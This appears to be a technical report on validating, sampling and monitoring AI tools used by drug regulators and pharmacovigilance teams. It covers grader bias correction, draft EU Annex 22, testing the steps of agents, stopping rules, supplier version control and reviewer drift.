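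GPT-4o-mini scored highest on two-section questions with the passages supplied, at 82.2%, although several of the other models were newer and larger. Drafting the reference answers may have given it an advantage. This single result could be chance, but it fits the earlier finding that models agree with each other more than with people. The grader should therefore come from a different developer than the tool.

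An AI grader is most defensible when it only has to decide whether a single passage supports a single claim. Assessors should still decide which facts a summary must contain and how much harm an error could do. Xiong and colleagues found that an AI judge's agreement with people depends greatly on the kind of judgement. When judging whether one-section questions were well made, it agreed with people on only eight of 20.

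To validate a grader, the team has two assessors label a set of claims blind and then compares the grader's labels with theirs. The set must include at least 29 wrong claims to demonstrate that the grader catches 90% of errors. If only 3% of claims are wrong, finding that many requires a random sample of nearly 1,000, so it takes less work to create wrong claims by altering true ones, provided the alterations resemble the tool's real mistakes. The team also needs to use a fixed version of the grader and validate it again when that version changes.

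Even a good grader gives a biased error rate. Take one that flags 80% of wrong claims and leaves 95% of right ones alone, and give it 10,000 claims of which 300 are wrong. It flags 240 of those and 485 right ones, for an apparent error rate of 7.25% instead of 3%. The team can correct for this:

true error rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.0725 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03. The correction depends on accurate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If specificity were 93% instead of 95%, the result would be close to zero. This uncertainty is tolerable during development, when the team only wants to know whether version 2 is better than version 1. For the acceptance test, assessors should read every flagged claim and a random sample of the others.

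### What regulators use themselves

*The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes Elsa, a language model that FDA introduced across the agency for tasks such as summarising and writing reports. FDA later announced plans to use agents in reviews before approval, inspections and administration. Its reported uses of AI grew by 148% between 2024 and 2025. Tablets & Capsules' *When AI Isn't Enough* adds that FDA has upgraded to Elsa 4.0 and joined more than 40 systems into a data platform called HALO, which it expects to make reviewers' analyses more efficient.

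Wider use and faster analysis don't show that the summaries are right. It isn't clear from public reporting how often Elsa invents or omits something, or whether FDA has tested assessors and Elsa together. FDARxBench has FDA co-authors and partial FDA funding, but it tested general models rather than Elsa. Useful results would give the counts from the summary test above for each version and each task, since a tool that writes good meeting notes may still summarise a toxicity study poorly.

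It is also uncertain who at FDA would set the pass mark. Bilodeau reports that Marty Makary, the commissioner who championed Elsa, has left, as have the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer. Makary's successor, Kyle Diamantas, called AI a top priority but resigned effective 4 December, and Sara Brenner was named as his replacement (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). Under an executive order, FDA now uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (FDA, 2026), so a search for its validation documents needs both terms.

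European regulators are building shared tools for finding information, drafting and summarising. In June, EMA (2026) listed validation and quality assurance as part of that work and said it was rolling out AI training across the network. In the foreword to EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026), two of the network's leaders want AI tools to be "robust, transparent, fair, and aligned with public trust". A tester can measure some of these qualities by counting. A robust summariser would include the same critical facts on every run, a transparent one would link each claim to a page that supports it, and a fair one would omit no more from a small company's untidy file than from a large company's neat one.

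### The dispute over language models in draft Annex 22

The dispute is about companies' use of these tools. Draft Annex 22 would bar companies from using language models for critical manufacturing work but allow them for less critical work if qualified staff checked that the output was suitable.

Language models fit the draft's other controls badly, which helps to explain the ban. Drapeau points to two problems beyond those with test data and confidence scores described earlier. Under the draft, systems should record which features of the input led to a decision. A language model asked for its reasons will write a plausible explanation, but that explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the model reached its answer. Companies should also control every change to a model, which is difficult when a supplier hosts the model and can alter it without telling them.

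A manufacturer could solve the last problem by running a fixed model on its own computers, as LEXI's developers intended regulators to do. Fixed settings can also remove much of the variation between runs. Neither step would address the unknown training data, the unreliable explanations or the errors that come with high confidence.

Many of the roughly 1,300 comments on the draft objected to barring models based on their type. In *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' group, said these comments clearly favoured an approach based on risk and use. In February, industry associations also asked regulators to allow language models even in critical work under a robust risk-based framework, and the regulators replied that they had no position yet (EMA, 2026). The European Commission lists support for innovation among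 the aims of the new rules.

Drapeau makes a version of this objection, arguing that drug makers already have controls for things that vary, such as people and potency tests on living cells, without demanding identical results.

The comparison with laboratory tests holds for variation but less well for errors. A laboratory can run a control sample of known potency beside each batch and see at once if the test has gone wrong. There is no such control for a new incident report, and a language model that summarises ten familiar reports correctly may still misread the eleventh. However, the type of model is a crude guide to harm. A fixed camera model that passes cracked vials could hurt far more people than a language model that garbles a cleaning record. Classifying models by use would be better, if manufacturers had to show test results for that use.

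EMA held a workshop on this question on 30 June and 1 July 2026, with an open day for experts and a closed day for the drafting group. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigns all six topics to speakers from industry or professional associations, including three topics to EFPIA, although EMA also invited academics and other regulators. The workshop focused on guardrails, which are controls that prevent, detect or contain a model's errors. EMA asked what evidence would show that guardrails work, how much human review would still be needed, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

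A guardrail that checked every claim against the file could have stopped at most two of the seven critical errors in the invented summaries. The other five were omissions, so the guardrail would have had no claim to check. A manufacturer should therefore measure what share of each kind of error a guardrail stops, as it would for a human reviewer.

Cuddy told O'Connell before the workshop that the group would decide whether the text could focus on a model's impact and the available safeguards rather than on the type of model. The final text is now expected in early 2027, and the ban remains in the published draft but is not binding. A company that hopes for a less strict final text can already use a model in noncritical work and collect the error counts it would need to argue for wider use.

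### Testing an agent's intermediate steps

Drapeau notes that the word "agent" doesn't appear in draft Annex 22, although suppliers are selling agents to drug companies. An agent that assesses stability data might search an application, extract results, pass them to a second agent that drafts a summary, and send the company a question. If each of five steps is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, all five will be right only about 90% of the time.

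Testing only the final text would show the 10% of failures, but not which step to repair. It could also pass runs that were right by luck. If the agent overlooks a report that contains no unfavourable findings, its summary may still be correct, but the same fault could make its summary of the next application wrong. Burugupalli and colleagues therefore want teams to validate the agent's steps as well as its result. These steps include its plan, searches, use of tools, hand-offs and contact with people.

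An agent that ranks hospitals for a trial can produce a misleading ranking even when one component correctly reads the protocol and another correctly finds past recruitment figures, if the hand-off between them leaves out the hospitals' current capacity. Even if every fact in its report is true, an agent that correctly notices slow recruitment might blame the hospitals when the real cause is that the entry criteria exclude too many patients.

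A reviewer can detect a fault like this only while the evidence for it is still in view. For the stability agent, the last good opportunities are:

| Step | Possible fault | What the final summary looks like | Where a reviewer can still see the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Misses a report with an unusual file name | Complete | List of documents found, next to the application's index |
| Extraction | Reads 0.8% as 0.3% | Normal, with a plausible number | Extracted value, next to the source page |
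| Hand-off | Drops the storage temperature | Correct but vague | Data sent, next to data received |
| Drafting | Turns "no trend detected" into "no change" | Reassuring | Draft, next to the extracted results |
| Sending a question | Asks for data already in the file | Unaffected | The message, before it leaves the agency |

Reviewers cannot check every step of the agent's work on every application without losing the time the agent saves. The team can test each step in advance by giving it correct input and scoring its output, then test the whole chain to find faults that arise between steps. Reviewers then check the steps that failed most often in these tests, and always check the last step before an irreversible action.

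FDARxBench tested search and reading separately. Its best search method placed the needed passage among the first ten for 81% of one-section questions, and models given the right passage answered 79% correctly. A tool that combined the two would be right about 64% of the time, assuming that the other nine passages did not make its answers less accurate and that a failed search always led to a wrong answer. Perfect search alone would raise that to 79%, and perfect reading alone to 81%, so a developer would have to improve both.

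The team can test the human checkpoints by planting faults inside the chain instead of in the finished text. For example, it might remove one stability report from the search results for a closed application and see whether the reviewer notices. If reviewers who see only the summary miss the gap and those who also see the list of documents find it, the software should display the list. The software should also save that list, along with every tool call and hand-off, because an agent may take a different route the next time and the first one could not be reconstructed without these records.

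## Reviewing by sample and monitoring after release

Safety teams receive more reports of suspected side effects than they can read closely. CIOMS describes a regulator whose database takes in about 8,000 reports a day, while software searches some 30 million earlier ones for duplicates. People see only a fraction of the results. They can still supervise such a tool by checking samples of its work, if they choose the samples well and decide beforehand how to respond to errors.

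### Which steps people can supervise by sample

Handling a report involves five main decisions. The last column of this table draws on CIOMS's examples and general advice.

| Step | Question | Role of tool and person |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Which patient, medicine and event does the document describe? | Tool extracts or translates; in both of CIOMS's examples, a person still checks everything |
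| Duplicate detection | Has someone already reported this case? | Tool decides; people check the groups they use in an investigation |
| Coding | Which standard term fits "felt woozy"? | Tool decides, with minimal human involvement |
| Seriousness | Did the patient die, go to hospital or suffer lasting harm? | Tool may sort; people review every "non-serious" report if it starts missing serious ones |
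| Causality | Could the medicine have caused the event? | Person decides, with the tool's estimate as support |

Coding suits sampling best, because a reviewer can compare "felt woozy" with "dizziness" in seconds. Intake is harder. In one of CIOMS's examples, a drug company used GPT-4 to fill in report fields from source documents. On average, it extracted 69.4 data points per case, of which people corrected 2.4, and saved about 20 minutes. But for reports from patient support programmes, its scores on individual fields ranged from 60% to 100%, so a team should sample by field and check the weaker fields more often.

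Another company has used a translation assistant since 2021, first for Portuguese and then for five more languages. Human translators check all the texts and now correct fewer than 10% of them. The team is considering checking only a sample, whose size would depend on the language.

For duplicates, the team has to check the pairs that the tool left apart as well as those it linked. In an early test of the regulator's software, 95% of the pairs it linked among vaccine reports and all of those it linked among reports on biological medicines were real duplicates. However, it found 77% of the known duplicates among the vaccine reports and only 13% among the reports on biological medicines, which a sample of linked pairs alone would not have shown.

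Randomly sampling unlinked pairs wouldn't help because matches are so rare. CIOMS calculates that if one report in ten has a duplicate in a database of a million, only one pair in ten million is a match. The team can run a looser search and have people check the extra pairs it finds, although this will still miss duplicates that neither search finds. Later versions of the software had an F1 above 0.9 in some tests. When CIOMS described the case, the regulator still had no solid quality plan for daily use, but it was planning periodic audits.

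In the Uppsala Monitoring Centre podcast interview *How to use artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance, part 1*, the statistician Niklas Norén says that a missed duplicate wastes some of an investigator's time, whereas wrongly removing an important report could delay the discovery of a new risk. He also warns that a tool can find almost every duplicate and still fail in practice if it flags so many false ones that reviewers become less attentive and miss the real ones.

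### Why causality still needs a person

Reports are often incomplete, and whether a medicine caused an event depends partly on the patient's other illnesses and medicines. CIOMS therefore expects human involvement in most tools that judge causality. Its example is a drug company's model trained on 50,000 past cases. On 20,000 other cases, the model identified 90% of the drug–event pairs that the company's experts had judged related. Of the pairs the model classified as related, the experts had judged 77.8% related.

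These two figures don't determine how often the model wrongly flags an unrelated pair. It flagged about 26% of unrelated pairs if half of all pairs were related, and about 6% if a fifth were. The company limited the work to reports collected through organised programmes, which it considered lower risk, and took all the cases from a period when its experts applied consistent methods. The result therefore measures how well the model reproduces one company's practice in fairly favourable conditions.

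CIOMS says it is well documented that experts often disagree about causality, but it gives no figure. A safety team has to measure how much its own experts disagree, and can then judge the tool against that figure. Disputed pairs should go to a person who can ask the reporter for more information.

### A sampling plan

CIOMS gives principles but doesn't specify sample sizes, so each team has to choose its own. The hypothetical team in the example below receives 10,000 reports a month. Its tool codes each report and rates its seriousness, and checking one report takes ten minutes.

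| Group, by the tool's rating | Reports a month | Checked |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal or life-threatening | 200 | All 200 |
| Other serious | 1,800 | 360 |
| Non-serious, with a warning sign | 1,000 | 300 |
| Other non-serious | 7,000 | 300 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,160 |

The checks take 193 hours a month, compared with 1,667 for reading everything. Warning signs might include the word "hospital", a newly approved medicine, low confidence, or disagreement with a second model run in parallel, which CIOMS mentions as an option. Software should draw the sample at random within each group from outputs the team has already accepted. If reviewers choose the cases themselves, they will tend to pick the ones that look odd, and errors that look plausible will go unchecked.

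The team should also draw the sample weekly, because companies have to send serious reports to regulators by a deadline, and a monthly check could find a misfiled one too late. CIOMS recommends closer monitoring just after release, so this team might double its checks of non-serious reports for the first three months.

As with an enriched test set, the team has to reweight what it finds. If checkers find six serious reports among the 300 with warning signs and one among the other 300, the six represent about 20 in their group and the one about 23, so the tool probably misrated around 43 serious reports that month. The estimate of 23 is very uncertain, because one error in 300 is compatible with anything from one to about 130 errors among the 7,000.

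### What a clean sample of 300 shows

Suppose the checkers find no errors among the 300 ordinary non-serious reports. By the same calculation as for a test with no errors, the team can say with 95% confidence that the tool misrates at most 1% of this group. But with 7,000 such reports a month, the tool could still be rating up to 70 serious reports a month as non-serious.

| Share of the group that is really serious | Missed reports a month | Chance that a sample of 300 is clean |
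|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7 | 74% |
| 0.5% | 35 | 22% |
| 1% | 70 | 5% |
| 2% | 140 | 0.2% |

A clean sample is therefore good evidence that the tool hasn't broken down, but it can't distinguish a tool that misses seven serious reports a month from one that misses none. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the team would need almost 3,000 clean checks, or ten months of samples. It can combine the months only if the tool, the incoming reports and the checkers' standards stay much the same.

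If the team had spread its 300 checks over all 10,000 reports, only about 210 would have covered ordinary non-serious reports, and the upper limit would have been 1.4%. The calculation also assumes that the checkers recognise every error. If they notice only half, a sample in which they find no errors is compatible with about 140 missed reports.

### Rules for stopping the tool

The team should write its stopping rules before release, because later on a backlog will make every error look like an exception. This team might use the following rules:

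| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A fatal or life-threatening report rated non-serious | Stop using the tool's seriousness ratings that day |
| Two or more serious reports in a month's random 300 | Stop using them until the team understands the cause |
| One serious report in the random 300 | Search for similar reports and double the next sample |
| Incoming reports outside the agreed range | People handle the affected group |
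| A change of version without notice | Stop until the team has retested the tool |

If the tool misrates 1% of the ordinary non-serious group, the second rule has an 80% chance of stopping it in any month. If it misrates 0.1%, the chance of a stop is about 4% a month, or 36% over a year. The team should therefore expect an occasional stop even when nothing has changed.

When a tool misses serious reports, CIOMS suggests that people review every report it has rated non-serious until they understand and fix the problem. This team would have to review 8,000 reports a month, which would take more than 1,300 hours, or about nine full-time staff. Without a plan for finding those staff, managers will be reluctant to stop the tool. CIOMS therefore recommends including AI tools in the organisation's business continuity plan, which covers how work continues when a system fails.

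### Why reviewers' corrections understate the errors

Many teams estimate a tool's error rate by counting how often reviewers correct it. That count leaves out every error the reviewers accept. In the GPT-4 example, people corrected 2.4 of 69.4 data points, or 3.5%, but they were reviewing fields the model had already filled in, so the true error rate could be higher. The same applies to the translation assistant, because its translators also start from the machine's text.

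A small, regular sample of unaided assessments can correct the estimate. Each month, the team randomly selects 200 reports that reviewers have already checked with the tool. Another assessor judges the original documents without seeing the tool's output or the first reviewer's decision. When the answers differ, a third person decides the correct answer without knowing which came from the tool.

After six months, the results for 1,200 reports might look like this:

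| | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tool errors corrected by reviewers | 14 | 1.2% |
| Tool errors accepted by reviewers | 22 | 1.8% |
| All tool errors | 36 | 3.0% |

Counting only the reviewers' corrections would have given an error rate of 1.2%, but the actual rate was 3%. The reviewers caught 39% of the errors, but because there were only 36 errors, the 95% interval is wide, from about 23% to 57%. A planted-error test can narrow that interval faster, but only the unaided stream also reveals kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

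The third person is essential because unaided assessors make mistakes too. If they are wrong on 5% of reports, they will add about 60 disagreements to the 36 that come from the tool. A team that counted every disagreement as a tool error would estimate an error rate nearly three times the true one.

The company with the translation assistant could do this before it stops full checking. Translators would translate a few hundred documents from scratch, and a safety physician would look for differences from the assistant's versions that could change a medical judgement. The company's current quality measure, BLEU, only compares wording, so the score might barely change if a translation dropped a "not".

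### The tool that moved to a new site

Even a well-run sample can miss errors that are concentrated in one place. In Pharmaceutical Online on 4 November 2026, Bhandari describes a tool trained elsewhere that underrated manufacturing deviations (departures from procedure) at a packaging site. The tool rated every deviation there low or medium, and the pattern emerged only when a periodic review compared several months of ratings across sites.

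Random sampling would have been slow to find this. Suppose the tool handled 100 deviations a month and each month underrated two high-risk ones from the packaging site. A 10% sample would have included at least one of the two in only 19% of months, and the checker might have approved the tool's rating anyway.

Comparing sites is quicker and takes less work. If the tool rates 15% of deviations elsewhere as high risk, the chance of seeing none among the first 20 from a new site is about 4%. Seeing none would be a good reason to have someone rate those 20 without the tool, though it wouldn't prove an error, because packaging may really have fewer high-risk deviations. The same comparison works for safety reports, grouped by country, language, type of reporter or medicine.

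### What draft Annex 22 requires after release

The European Commission summarises this part of Annex 22 as "continuous oversight". In clauses 10.1 to 10.4 of the draft, PIC/S sets out four duties for manufacturers:

- **Change control (10.1).** Before release, the manufacturer puts the model, the surrounding system and the whole process under formal control. It documents every later change, including changes to the physical objects the model examines, and evaluates whether to retest. It has to justify any decision not to.
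- **Configuration control (10.2).** The manufacturer takes effective measures to detect unauthorised changes to the model.
- **Performance monitoring (10.3).** It regularly checks the model's performance on its defined measures, to detect problems such as deteriorating light in front of a camera.
- **Input monitoring (10.4).** It regularly checks whether incoming data still fall within the intended use, and defines measures of drift.

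PIC/S sets no frequencies or limits for these checks. Although the duties are written for manufacturers, a safety team could adopt all four.

At the packaging site, change control should have prevented the problem, since using the tool at a new site changes the process. Input monitoring could have revealed it within days, because the new descriptions lacked words that were common in the training data. Performance monitoring would have taken longer, since someone first had to establish the right answers.

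However, monitoring inputs does not detect changes in the rules. If a regulator adds to its list of events that always count as serious, the incoming reports will look the same as before, but some of the tool's answers will be wrong. A team therefore needs to track changes in the rules as well as in the data.

For safety reports, useful measures include the weekly share of each language and source, the length of the text, the share of scanned documents, and the share of words or medicines that the tool has rarely processed. Teams can base the limits on past variation. If scanned documents have made up 8% to 12% of reports every week for the past year, a rise to 25% deserves attention even if nobody has found an error yet.

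### When to test again

A new version of a tool can have the same accuracy as the old one and still make different mistakes. If both versions are right on 950 of 1,000 test reports, the new one may have fixed 30 old errors and introduced 30 new ones. Reviewers who have learned where the old version fails won't know to check for the new errors. The team should compare the versions case by case and read every answer that changed from right to wrong.

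| Change | What could go wrong | Test before use |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, prompt or confidence threshold | Errors move to other kinds of case | Full test set, with both versions compared |
| New site, country or type of medicine | The tool relies on features that are missing there | New cases from that group, with its own pass mark |
| New document format | The tool misses fields or reads them in the wrong order | The same cases in the old and new formats |
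| New coding dictionary or rule | The reference answers are out of date | Relabelled cases, including ones the change affects |
| New group of reviewers | They catch fewer errors | The new reviewers and the tool together |

Not every change needs a full validation. CIOMS suggests keeping a set of inputs with known answers to run after each change, and focusing human checks on whatever has changed. If a supplier improves how a tool reads Japanese, most of the extra checks should be on Japanese reports, with some on reports in other languages in case the change affected those too.

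For tools that change regularly, CIOMS points to the predetermined change control plan, which regulators in the US, Canada and the UK have described for medical devices. The developer specifies in advance which changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what their benefits and risks are. Such a plan would suit the translation assistant, since it learns from translators' corrections at regular intervals.

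### Tools that a supplier can change

A company that rents a tool over the internet may not learn that it has changed until the answers look different. PIC/S expects a manufacturer to hold and review a model's documentation even when a supplier trained and tested the model. CIOMS holds the organisation that runs the safety system accountable for overseeing the tool, whoever does the work. The vendor owns and updates the translation assistant, but the drug company checks its own sample of the results.

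The contract should therefore give the customer:

- a fixed version, with a version number recorded beside every output
- notice of any change, long enough to run a full test
- access to the old version during that test, and a way back to it afterwards
- a description of the change, including changes to the supplier's own filters and instructions.

The customer also needs to detect changes that the supplier didn't announce, which it can do by sending the same set of old reports through the tool every day and comparing the answers. If a change affects 2% of answers, a set of 50 reports has a 64% chance of showing it and a set of 200 has a 98% chance. If the tool uses a language model whose answers vary between runs, the customer first has to measure the normal variation and then look for variation beyond that. The reports for this daily check shouldn't come from the acceptance test, because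 the supplier will see them every day and could tune the tool to them.

If a supplier won't keep the version fixed or give notice of changes, past test results are weak evidence of how the tool will perform next month. The company can still use the tool where a person does the whole task anyway, but it shouldn't rely on reviewing only a sample of the output.

### Reviewers who drift towards the tool

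Reviewers' standards can change too. Many reports are borderline, such as one about a patient who spent a few hours in an emergency department and went home. If the tool rates hundreds of these as non-serious, reviewers may gradually come to accept that rating as correct. They will then correct the tool less often and agree with each other more, so the monthly figures will seem to show that the tool has improved. Monitoring reviewers for consistency, as PIC/S proposes, would not detect this, because they are becoming more consistent.

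If the same people work in both streams, the unaided stream won't reliably reveal the change in their standard either, because they apply the new standard there too. The team needs a baseline from before the tool was introduced. Reviewers rate 100 borderline reports before release, then rate the same reports a year later without the tool, mixed in with other work.

Suppose the reviewers first called 60 of the 100 reports serious and now call 48 serious, while the tool calls 45 serious. Fifteen reports went from serious to non-serious and three went the other way. If the reviewers were only being inconsistent, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. They have moved towards the tool's standard, unless the rules changed in the meantime. Assessors who have never used the tool can rate the same reports to help separate the tool's influence from a general change in practice.

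The new standard isn't necessarily worse, and the team may decide that the reviewers used to be too cautious. But someone responsible for the process should make that decision and write it into the rules, so that the team doesn't adopt the tool's standard without anyone having approved it.

The problem gets worse when a developer retrains a tool on its reviewers' decisions. The tool's output influences those decisions, so the next version is trained on the previous version's tendencies as if they were correct answers. CIOMS warns of a similar "vicious circle" when people don't disclose that AI produced part of a reference standard. To prevent this, the team should record whether reviewers made each label with or without the tool's help, and test every new version only against labels made without it.
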